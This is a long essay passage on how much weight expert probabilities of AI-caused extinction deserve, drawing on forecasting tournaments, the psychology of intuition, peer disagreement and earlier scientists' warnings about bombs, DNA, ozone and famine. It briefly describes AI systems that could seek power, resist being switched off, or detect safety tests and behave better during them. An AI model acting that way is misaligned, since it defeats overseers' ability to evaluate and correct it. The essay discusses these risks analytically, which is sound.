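The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament is due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts put the probability at 9 per cent and the superforecasters at 1 per cent. The results will help to show who understands the pace of AI. But a forecaster could get every question right and still be wrong about whether very capable systems would seek power or whether people could stop them.

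Most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from questions about the next two years. In one large project that compared superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for distant ones, so they turned to reciprocal scoring.

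Even the outcome in 2100 will do little to show which group forecast better. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.62 per cent and the AI experts gave it 97 per cent, so if humanity survives, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. Extinction caused by AI would favour the experts by a factor of about eight, but no one would be left to score the forecasts.

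## How much weight an expert's probability can bear

Hinton calls his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent a gut feeling. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman worked out together when a professional's gut feeling deserves trust. Klein had spent much of his career studying people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders who notice that a building is about to collapse. Kahneman had mostly studied intuition that fails, including his own. As a young man, he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he remained just as confident.

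### When an expert's intuition is reliable

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), treat intuition as a kind of recognition, in which something in a situation reminds the expert of earlier cases and brings the answer to mind. A nurse on a ward for newborn babies can sometimes tell that an infant has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. This is possible because infected babies show early signs, and because she has seen many babies and soon learned which were ill. Skilled intuition therefore needs a regular environment, in which the same signs usually precede the same result, and long practice with quick, clear feedback.

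Confidence is no substitute for either. People feel sure when everything they know fits together, and very thin evidence can fit together perfectly well.

Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found real skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, doctors and auditors were in both groups. An auditor may be excellent at checking what customers owe and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. Neither the professionals nor the people who consult them can easily see where that skill ends.

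Long-range political forecasting fails the test badly. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, since large-scale history is too complex to predict. Their example is that the twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody can specify, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

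Tetlock also found that experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. The superforecasters in his later tournaments did well when forecasting a year or so ahead, which means the pessimistic result applies mainly to longer periods, such as the decades that most forecasts of extinction from AI cover.

### Which claims an AI pioneer can judge

The table applies the two conditions to claims that people make when they warn about extinction, or dismiss the warning. The entries are rough.

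| Claim | When researchers find out if they were right | Similar cases they have seen |
|---|---|---|
| A new training method will reduce a network's errors | Within hours or months | Thousands |
| AI models will reach a certain ability by a certain year | After some years | Dozens |
| AI will take over most of a profession's work | After a decade or more | Very few |
| A system much smarter than people will seek power | Not yet | None, though weaker systems offer partial analogies |
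| Companies and governments will keep such a system under control | Not yet | None, and AI researchers rarely study how governments handled other technologies |

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all have excellent grounds for their intuitions about training networks. Their grounds are weaker for the questions further down the table, and the probability of extinction depends on all of those questions. Hinton's mistaken radiology forecast was about a profession rather than networks. LeCun's assurance that engineers will make AI safe step by step, as they did with jet engines, is also partly a forecast about companies, so his technical record supports it no more than Hinton's record supports his warning.

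Even long experience can mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such environments "wicked" because their feedback is misleading. AI safety testing may be becoming one. If models can detect a test, as Coxon said, and behave better during it, researchers will see repeated reassuring results and become more confident without good reason.

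Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition, so an explicit argument can be sound even if nobody has relevant experience. Anyone can examine the four-step argument for extinction without trusting Hinton's instincts. But the argument contains no numbers, so Hinton relies on intuition when he goes from saying extinction could happen to giving it a probability of 10 to 20 per cent. Kahneman and Klein would expect intuition to be poor in this situation.

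The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer another way to see the limits of a pioneer's authority. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Collins had spent many years talking to physicists who study gravitational waves. In one experiment, he and a physicist answered written questions about the subject, and nine researchers tried to tell them apart. Seven couldn't decide, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

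An AI researcher could learn to discuss epidemics or arms control at that level, and a political scientist could do the same for neural networks. But this takes years of contact with the other field, and a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks doesn't show that someone has put in those years. Nobody has contributory expertise in controlling a superintelligence, because none has ever existed.

### How an outsider can choose between rival experts

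Most people who hear Hinton and LeCun disagree can't check their technical claims. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* whether a layperson in this position can still have good reasons to trust one expert over another. He suggests looking at the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

Laypeople often can't judge whether the premises of an expert's argument are true, but they can notice whether one expert keeps answering objections while the other leaves them unanswered. LeCun said a machine would have no drive to dominate, and Russell replied that it could resist being switched off without such a drive. A reader without technical training can see that this reply addresses LeCun's claim, and can look for LeCun's answer. Goldman warns against judging by how quickly and smoothly someone replies,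 because debaters and well-coached witnesses can do that without knowing more.

Credentials don't help much in deciding how much weight to give an expert's probability. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about the risk, yet they won the same award for the same body of work, and the award committee was judging their research, not their views on the future of humanity.

Experts' interests can greatly affect their conclusions. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the reports paid for by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those paid for by drug companies. Almost everybody in the AI debate has some stake in it, and a bias shared by a whole field is harder to see than one person's. Researchers in any field may exaggerate the importance of their subject because their funding depends on it, and this could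 affect both those who promise that AI will transform the world and those who study its dangers.

Goldman thinks track records are often the best evidence, because everybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it now, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. Hinton's belief in neural networks has passed such a test, because anyone can now use a chatbot, but his warning can't pass one in time to be useful.

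Some philosophers doubt that this approach works. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that it won't reliably take people from doubt to a better-justified judgement. That seems largely right for the question of extinction. A layperson can rule out some bad arguments and discount some interested parties, but is still left with several well-informed people who disagree. It would then be reasonable to remain unsure who is right, but that doesn't mean treating the risk as zero.

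### Whether anyone can put a number on it

Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should give these estimates no weight. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting past cases, deriving it from a trusted theory, or pointing to a record of good forecasts.

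Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by about 20 per cent, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Earlier scientific warnings are another possible comparison group, but their record shows how often scientists' warnings came true, not how often machines take over.

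A theory can let experts estimate the probability of an event nobody has recorded, such as an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Forecasters have nothing comparable for AI. Some have estimated when it will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but that assumption is much less secure and has no bearing on whether people would lose control.

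The remaining reason to trust a forecaster's probability is their record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record doesn't show that someone estimates tiny risks accurately. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability for every question, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. One always reports the true figure, while the other never goes below 1 per cent, so a one-in-a-million risk becomes 1 per cent. Their answers differ on only about one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. An organiser would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would get the better score. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, so someone could have an outstanding record and still exaggerate tiny risks ten-thousandfold.

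They also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and among safety researchers a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. But they deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict AI have to prove their case. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but it can't settle whether the estimates are too high or too low, because AI researchers also have reasons to think their life's work is harmless, as Bengio found.

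Psychology gives some independent support to the charge that experts make these numbers up on the spot. In an example from Kahneman and Klein, researchers ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and ask another group the same question about $30,000. When both groups then estimate the average price, their answers can differ by about $35,000, half the gap between the two figures. Derbyshire put a figure of 10 per cent to Hinton in the same way. People also tend to answer an easier question than the one they were asked. When told that a student could read fluently at four, most people guess that her university marks are about as exceptional, although the two are only loosely related. Someone asked about extinction may instead be judging how impressive the latest model seems, or how silly its mistakes are.

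The spread of estimates in the tournament is consistent with this. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. People also don't understand each other's numbers very well. When Lina Khan headed the Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would reserve the word "optimist" for a figure about a thousand times lower.

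### Why refusing to give a number doesn't settle anything

Scott Alexander has often defended assigning probabilities to events that happen only once. His essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* lists the destruction of humanity by AI alongside an election and a landing on Mars. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that such probabilities are acceptable in principle. They object to the estimates for AI extinction, because so little evidence supports them, and to governments limiting people's freedom on the basis of those estimates.

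But a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide whether to restrict AI. One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in either of their claims, that restricting AI development is unnecessary and that it would make extinction more likely. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

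A decision may not need a precise figure. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of whatever risk there is, and costs as much as a government would normally spend to save 80,000 lives. With 8 billion people alive, the rule is worth its cost if

risk × 0.1 × 8,000,000,000 > 80,000

which is true for any risk above 0.01 per cent. Hinton and a colleague who says 1 per cent could argue for years about who is right and still both support the rule. A minister who rejects it because the probability is unknowable is acting as if the risk were below one in ten thousand, or as if the rule wouldn't work.

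Narayanan and Kapoor would object that, with billions of lives at stake, this sort of arithmetic can justify almost any measure against almost any imaginable disaster. They are right if it counts only the benefits. If the rule were as likely to raise the risk by a tenth as to lower it by a tenth, its expected benefit would be zero, however large the risk. The case for the rule therefore depends on what it would do, and people know more about that from other industries than they know about superintelligence.

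Another reader pointed out that the probability depends on how people respond to the risk. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, they could sensibly estimate the danger of doing nothing, and governments could then decide how to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work on making their products controllable to satisfy customers, and nobody can say how much of that work a forecast "without safety measures" should leave out. This is a good reason to ask forecasters which policies they are assuming, as with Williams's 70 per cent, but it doesn't make their forecasts useless, although the reader thought it did.

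Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that nobody can tell from the evidence whether 1 or 10 per cent is closer to the truth. They haven't shown that the risk is low enough to ignore, and they don't claim to have.

### When equally informed people disagree

Hinton lowered his own estimate from above 50 per cent because other people thought the risk was smaller. Philosophers have argued for twenty years about whether people should adjust their views in this way.

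David Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. They are equally good at arithmetic, so neither has reason to assume the other made the mistake, and both should become much less confident in their answers. Adam Elga defends a more general version, called the equal weight view, in which people should give a disagreeing peer's opinion as much weight as their own. A peer is someone they would have considered just as likely to be right before learning of the disagreement.

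Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores how well each person reasoned. If one of the friends added correctly, the figures on the bill support her answer even after her friend disagrees. Likewise, if Hinton's argument is sound and LeCun's objections fail, Hinton would be disregarding good evidence by moving towards LeCun's view. But both men presumably think their own argument is the sound one.

Elga himself allows an exception for subjects such as ethics and politics, where people who disagree about one question usually disagree about many related ones. Each may then conclude that the other is less likely to be right. Hinton and LeCun disagree about language models, fixed guardrails and whether goals lead to power-seeking, so each could decline to treat the other as a peer. But then everyone in the debate could keep their current estimate. Christensen asks people to judge the other person's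 reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. By that standard Hinton and LeCun look very much like peers, at least on technical questions, and LeCun would have as much reason to raise his estimate as Hinton had to lower his.

Even people who agree to give equal weight have to choose how to combine the numbers. Suppose one researcher says 50 per cent and a colleague says 1 per cent. The ordinary average is

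(50 + 1) ÷ 2 = 25.5 per cent

The alternative is to average the odds geometrically. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 50 per cent is 1 to 1, or 1, and 1 per cent is 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. The geometric average is the square root of their product:

√(1 × 0.0101) ≈ 0.1005

Odds of 0.1005 correspond to a probability of 0.1005 ÷ 1.1005, or about 9 per cent. The same two opinions therefore average to either 25.5 or about 9 per cent, depending on the method, and Hinton's public range of 10 to 20 per cent lies between those figures.

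Ordinary averaging makes sense if one of the two researchers understands the danger correctly and nobody can tell which. Geometric averaging gives more weight to the difference between 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent, which barely changes an ordinary average. It also gives the same answer whether people combine their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. If both researchers see evidence that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, geometric averaging gives about 29 per cent in either order. Ordinary averaging gives 58 per cent if they combine first and 42 per cent if they update first. A defender of ordinary averaging can reply that the evidence should also shift our trust towards the more worried researcher, whose view it favours.

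Geometric averaging has its own weakness, because the result can depend heavily on how close to zero a very low estimate is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who gives 99 per cent, with LeCun, whose estimate is effectively zero. If "effectively zero" means one in ten thousand, the geometric average of their odds gives a probability of about 9 per cent. If it means one in a million, the result is about 1 per cent, and if it means exactly zero, the result is zero whatever Yampolskiy says. The ordinary average stays close to 50 per cent in all three cases, because Yampolskiy's estimate accounts for almost all of it.

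In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay competition about AI forecasts, Bates argues that ordinary averages mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI was about 1.6 per cent. Anyone who quotes a combined figure should say how they combined the estimates, because the method can affect the result more than adding another hundred experts would.

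Deference also hides information from everyone else. If the researchers who say 50 and 1 per cent both move to 25.5, a journalist who interviews them will report that two experts agree. Hinton avoided this problem at the METR session by giving both his independent impression, based on his own reasoning, and the figure he reached after allowing for others' views. Most surveys collect a single number without specifying which of the two respondents should give.

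### Why high stakes justify a warning but not a higher number

A scientist may speak out without believing a disaster is likely. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and that the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the possible harm from such a mistake inductive risk.

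For a warning, the scientist has to compare a false alarm with a failure to speak. If *p* is the probability of danger, warning is the better choice when

*p* × harm from staying silent > (1 − *p*) × harm from a false alarm

The threshold for speaking out is 1 per cent if silence about a real danger would be 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, and 10 per cent if it would be only nine times as harmful. Of two researchers who both put the risk at 5 per cent, one could therefore sign open letters while the other says nothing. LeCun considers public fear of extinction very destructive, so he has reason to set a higher threshold than Hinton even if they agreed on the risk.

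Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner that scientists could avoid these value judgements by reporting only the probability and leaving the decision to others. Rudner had already argued that choosing a probability also means accepting a claim, that the figure is correct. Heather Douglas has since shown that such choices begin as early as when scientists classify their data. She discusses a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed cancer. Somebody had to decide how to classify the doubtful slides, and an error in either direction could harm people.

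Douglas argues that values may help a scientist decide how much evidence is enough, but must not take the place of evidence. A researcher who thinks the chance of extinction is 2 per cent can reasonably warn the public, because 2 per cent is alarming, but would mislead people by saying 20 per cent to make them listen.

The line is harder to keep when someone has no exact figure in mind. Hinton says he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious, and a person whose honest range runs from 1 to 20 per cent may well choose the upper end for that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor note that one common scoring rule rewards such caution, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gave zero probability to an event that then happens. Listeners can treat such a warning as good evidence that the speaker's estimate is above some threshold, but they can't learn much more without knowing the threshold.

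### What a pioneer's change of mind proves

How far a warning should raise a listener's own estimate depends on how much more likely the warning was if the danger is serious than if it isn't. Suppose a particular pioneer would warn the public with a chance of 0.6 if the danger is serious and 0.2 if it is not. These figures are invented, but they describe someone who is a fairly good judge and sometimes raises false alarms. A listener who starts at 5 per cent should then move to

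(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.03 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 14 per cent

The warning nearly triples the estimate because it was three times as likely in a dangerous world as in one without serious danger. If the pioneer were quick to warn, with a 0.5 chance of doing so even without serious danger, the estimate would be only 6 per cent. For this reason, a change of mind is usually more informative than a long-held view. Yudkowsky was warning before modern language models existed, so we learn little about them from his continued warnings. Hinton and Bengio had reasons to keep believing that their work was harmless, so a false alarm from them is less likely.

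The 5 per cent must also come from a source independent of Hinton. If a listener takes it from a survey of AI researchers, many of whom had already heard Hinton's view, and then raises it because of Hinton, they count some of the same evidence twice.

The calculation assumes that the listener picked this pioneer in advance. In practice people hear about whoever speaks out. Suppose there are ten equally eminent researchers, and the newspapers would have reported a warning from any of them. The chance that at least one would warn is

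1 − 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.9999 if the danger is serious

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.893 if it is not

So a headline about some pioneer's warning was almost certain in either case, and it raises the estimate only from 5 to about 5.6 per cent. Knowing only that one of the field's founders now fears extinction is much weaker evidence than it sounds.

We usually know more than that, because we can also count the people who didn't warn. The Turing Award committee chose Hinton, Bengio and LeCun in 2018, before Hinton and Bengio raised the alarm, so it didn't pick them to support a conclusion about extinction. With the same invented chances, each warning multiplies the odds by 3 (0.6 ÷ 0.2), and LeCun's refusal to warn halves them (0.4 ÷ 0.8). Together they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 4.5, which raises a probability of 5 per cent to about 19 per cent.

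All these results assume that, once we know whether the danger is serious, the pioneers decide independently whether to warn of it. Learning that Hinton had warned would then not help us predict whether Bengio would. This assumption is plainly not quite true, because the pioneers read the same papers, were startled by the same chatbots and talk to each other, and Bengio adopted Hinton's argument about digital minds.

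Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. If a follower is just as likely to agree with the guru when the guru is wrong as when he is right, the follower's agreement adds no evidence, however many followers there are. If Bengio followed Hinton in this way, only Hinton's warning and LeCun's dissent would count. Together they would multiply the odds by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, raising the estimate to only about 7 per cent instead of 19.

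Language models, which learn from much the same texts, come closer to this extreme than people do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90 per cent of the models' estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, far narrower than the range among human experts.

But Bengio is not a blind follower. Goldman allows that a second expert's agreement adds some evidence if he considered objections to the first expert's view and would have rejected it had they succeeded. Bengio spent over a year debating LeCun and others, and said he would like them to convince him. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady goes further and argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to agree with Coady is that choosing whom to follow can take skill. If someone who knows the field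 well picks Hinton over LeCun, that choice is some evidence in Hinton's favour. If we accept the invented chances, the right figure for the three pioneers is therefore probably between 7 and 19 per cent, but most of the uncertainty is about those chances.

Dependence has the opposite effect on the headline about one pioneer in ten, making it stronger evidence. If all ten always agreed, there would be only one chance of a false alarm, and a warning from any of them would again raise the estimate to 14 per cent. But they don't always agree, since LeCun has not joined the warnings.

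## Earlier scientists who warned about dangerous technologies

Scientists warned about dangerous technologies long before modern AI. We now know how some of those warnings turned out, and these cases show what made some of them right and others wrong.

| Warning | Main opponents | Cost to those who warned | What people did | Did the danger prove real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report and Szilard's petition, 1945 | The army and the bomb project's senior scientists | Lost security clearances and careers in weapons work | The United States bombed two cities without a demonstration | The arms race did; a surprise nuclear attack has not come |
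| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | Supporters of nuclear deterrence | Little, since most signers were already famous | Scientists from both blocs began to meet; governments later limited tests | Unknown, because there has been no nuclear war |
| Norbert Wiener on learning machines, 1960 | The computer scientist Arthur Samuel | None evident | Nothing specific | Partly, on a small scale |
| Paul Ehrlich on famine, 1968 | Economists | A lasting reputation for error | Farmers adopted better crops | Not on the scale he forecast |
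| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | James Watson and other biologists | Delays to their own research | A moratorium, then safety rules, later relaxed | No documented accident harmed the public |
| The ozone layer, 1974 | Chemical companies | Years of attacks from industry | A treaty phased out the chemicals | Yes |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Some climate scientists and defence officials | Damage to Carl Sagan's scientific reputation | No measure due clearly to the warning | Unknown, and researchers still dispute its size |

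### The atomic scientists

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In 1939 he drafted Albert Einstein's letter urging the American government to work on a bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. By the spring of 1945 Germany was losing the war, and Szilard wanted to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan.

He was one of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory who wrote a secret report that June under the physicist James Franck. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for long, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. The seven expected other countries to catch up in three or four years, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before anyone used it in war. The Soviet Union tested its first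 bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Spies had helped the Soviets, so the forecast was partly lucky, but its main reasoning was sound.

The seven were much less accurate about the weapon. They thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be possible in ten years. Their colleagues at Los Alamos, where the army was designing the bomb, tested one that powerful five weeks later, and the first full-scale hydrogen bomb, in 1952, was about 500 times stronger. They also predicted that a rival would be strongly tempted to strike first, because retaliation would be difficult. Missiles hidden in submarines later made retaliation very hard to prevent. The scientists had rightly warned that they could not speak authoritatively about international policy.

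Other experts on the project disagreed with them. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who advised the government, saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Szilard then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb in the war against Japan, and 59 people signed it, according to the notes to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. He rewrote it to win more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Seventy people signed it, only 11 more than the first version.

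The number of signatures is a poor measure of opinion on the project, since many workers did not know they were building a bomb. In a July poll of 150 Chicago scientists, 46 per cent chose "a military demonstration in Japan", followed by a new chance to surrender. The phrase could mean bombing an empty bay or a city, so both sides could claim the result. Only 13 per cent wanted no military use.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back until August, and Truman never saw it. Officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". The museum reports that most of them did not continue in weapons work after the war, some because they couldn't get a security clearance and others because they objected to the work.

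Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, asked to leave Los Alamos in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany had given up its bomb project. In *Rotblat Account*, taken from an essay he wrote forty years later, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. After he made the request, intelligence officers produced a thick file accusing him of spying, which their chief admitted was worthless, and a box with all his research notes disappeared on the train to New York. He spent the rest of his career in medical physics. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

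Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed on the Manhattan Project. Most often they said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives, and others feared for their careers. He thought the majority were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Their decision to stay is therefore poor evidence that they thought the bomb was safe for the world.

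In 1955 Rotblat joined Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and eight other scientists in signing the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto*. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", mainly through radioactive dust. The manifesto also claimed that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". It gave no figures to support this, but Edward Teller, who knew as much about hydrogen bombs as anyone alive, wanted the United States to build more of them.

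The manifesto led to a conference in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met. There has been no nuclear war since, but this tells us less than it seems to. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the 71 years from 1955 to 2026 would have been

0.99⁷¹ ≈ 49 per cent

and if it had been 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would have been

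0.999⁷¹ ≈ 93 per cent

So the long peace is only about twice as likely under the smaller risk. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should now lean slightly towards the lower one.

### The biologists who stopped their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had combined DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some colleagues worried that bacteria carrying the combined DNA might escape and spread cancer. Berg recalls in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that when he lectured on the work in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people argued over the hazards until midnight.

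In July 1974 Berg, Watson and others published a letter asking researchers to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to drugs or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

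The following February, scientists met with lawyers and reporters at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards. Under the two principles given in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. They could therefore do low-risk work in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed special rooms or weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside. According to *Asilomar '75* (2008), a blog post on Berg's later recollections, Watson had signed the letter but now opposed any regulation, and the meeting overruled him.

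The American government turned these ideas into rules in 1976 and began to relax them within three years. By then researchers had tested part of the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. A single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Over the next twenty years scientists carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and nobody documented a public health hazard.

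Watson was therefore right about the accidents, though he could not have proved it in 1975. The precautions were also a small burden compared with the harm that people feared, and scientists could undo them. But the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. A treaty banning those weapons came into force a month after the meeting, and *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses both anniversaries. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly broke it with a programme that used genetic engineering, so the good safety record covers only people who were trying to avoid harm.

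### Ozone and nuclear winter

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off them. Each chlorine atom then attacks ozone, the gas that shields life from much of that light:

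Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Chemists could measure both reactions in a laboratory, but they did not yet know how much ozone the atmosphere would lose.

DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, argued that the theory was unproven. A trade magazine suggested that Rowland might be working for the KGB, and industry groups avoided him for years. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued to grow. Meanwhile, the American National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual loss of ozone from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984.

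A year later three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this, because none had included the reactions on icy clouds in the polar stratosphere. Rowland and Molina were right about chlorine but had not foreseen where it would do the most damage. By 1987, when governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs, DuPont had come to support international limits. Governments later agreed to a full phase-out. Rowland and Molina shared a Nobel Prize in 1995. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

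The warning about nuclear winter began with a similar physical argument. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the land below. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated in *Science* that a large nuclear war could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. Sagan had already announced the result in a popular magazine in October, which annoyed scientists who thought he should have waited.

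The calculation treated the atmosphere as a single column of air above dry land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model with winds and oceans and found much milder cooling, closer to autumn than to winter. They judged the chance of a global apocalypse from this cause vanishingly small. The original team reduced its own estimates in 1990. But in 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues ran a modern climate model and found that smoke from a full-scale war would rise so high that it stayed up for years, cooling the planet by an average of 7 to 8 °C. In 2018 a Los Alamos group found that a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, would put far less soot into the upper atmosphere than Robock's group had estimated.

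These researchers agree that smoke blocks sunlight, but they disagree about how much of a city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Forest fires and volcanoes are only partial guides. Expert opinion has moved in both directions since 1983, so anyone who treated the 1986 revision as final would have been too reassured. Mikhail Gorbachev later said the research had encouraged him to seek arms cuts, though he had many other reasons.

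### Ehrlich on famine and Wiener on machines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was lost. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines in that decade killed a few million people. World population has more than doubled since the book came out, and food production has grown faster.

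Ehrlich understood how animal populations outgrow their food supply, but his famine forecast depended on how quickly farmers could raise their yields. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers planted new varieties that Norman Borlaug had bred in Mexico. Ehrlich also lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon, who let him choose five metals and wagered that their inflation-adjusted prices would fall between 1980 and 1990. All five fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Metal prices depend on much besides population, so the bet was a weaker test of his views than the famine forecast.

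However, Ehrlich was the lead author of a companion paper to the 1983 nuclear-winter study. In that companion paper, twenty biologists wrote that they could not exclude human extinction. Readers who remembered his famine predictions had good reason to discount his judgement. But other people had calculated the temperatures the paper used, so his record had little bearing on whether those temperatures were right.

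Norbert Wiener's warning is the closest in subject to Hinton's. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he discussed a program by Arthur Samuel that had learned to play draughts better than Samuel did. Wiener reasoned that a machine can act too fast for people to understand what it is doing in time to intervene. He wrote that we had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

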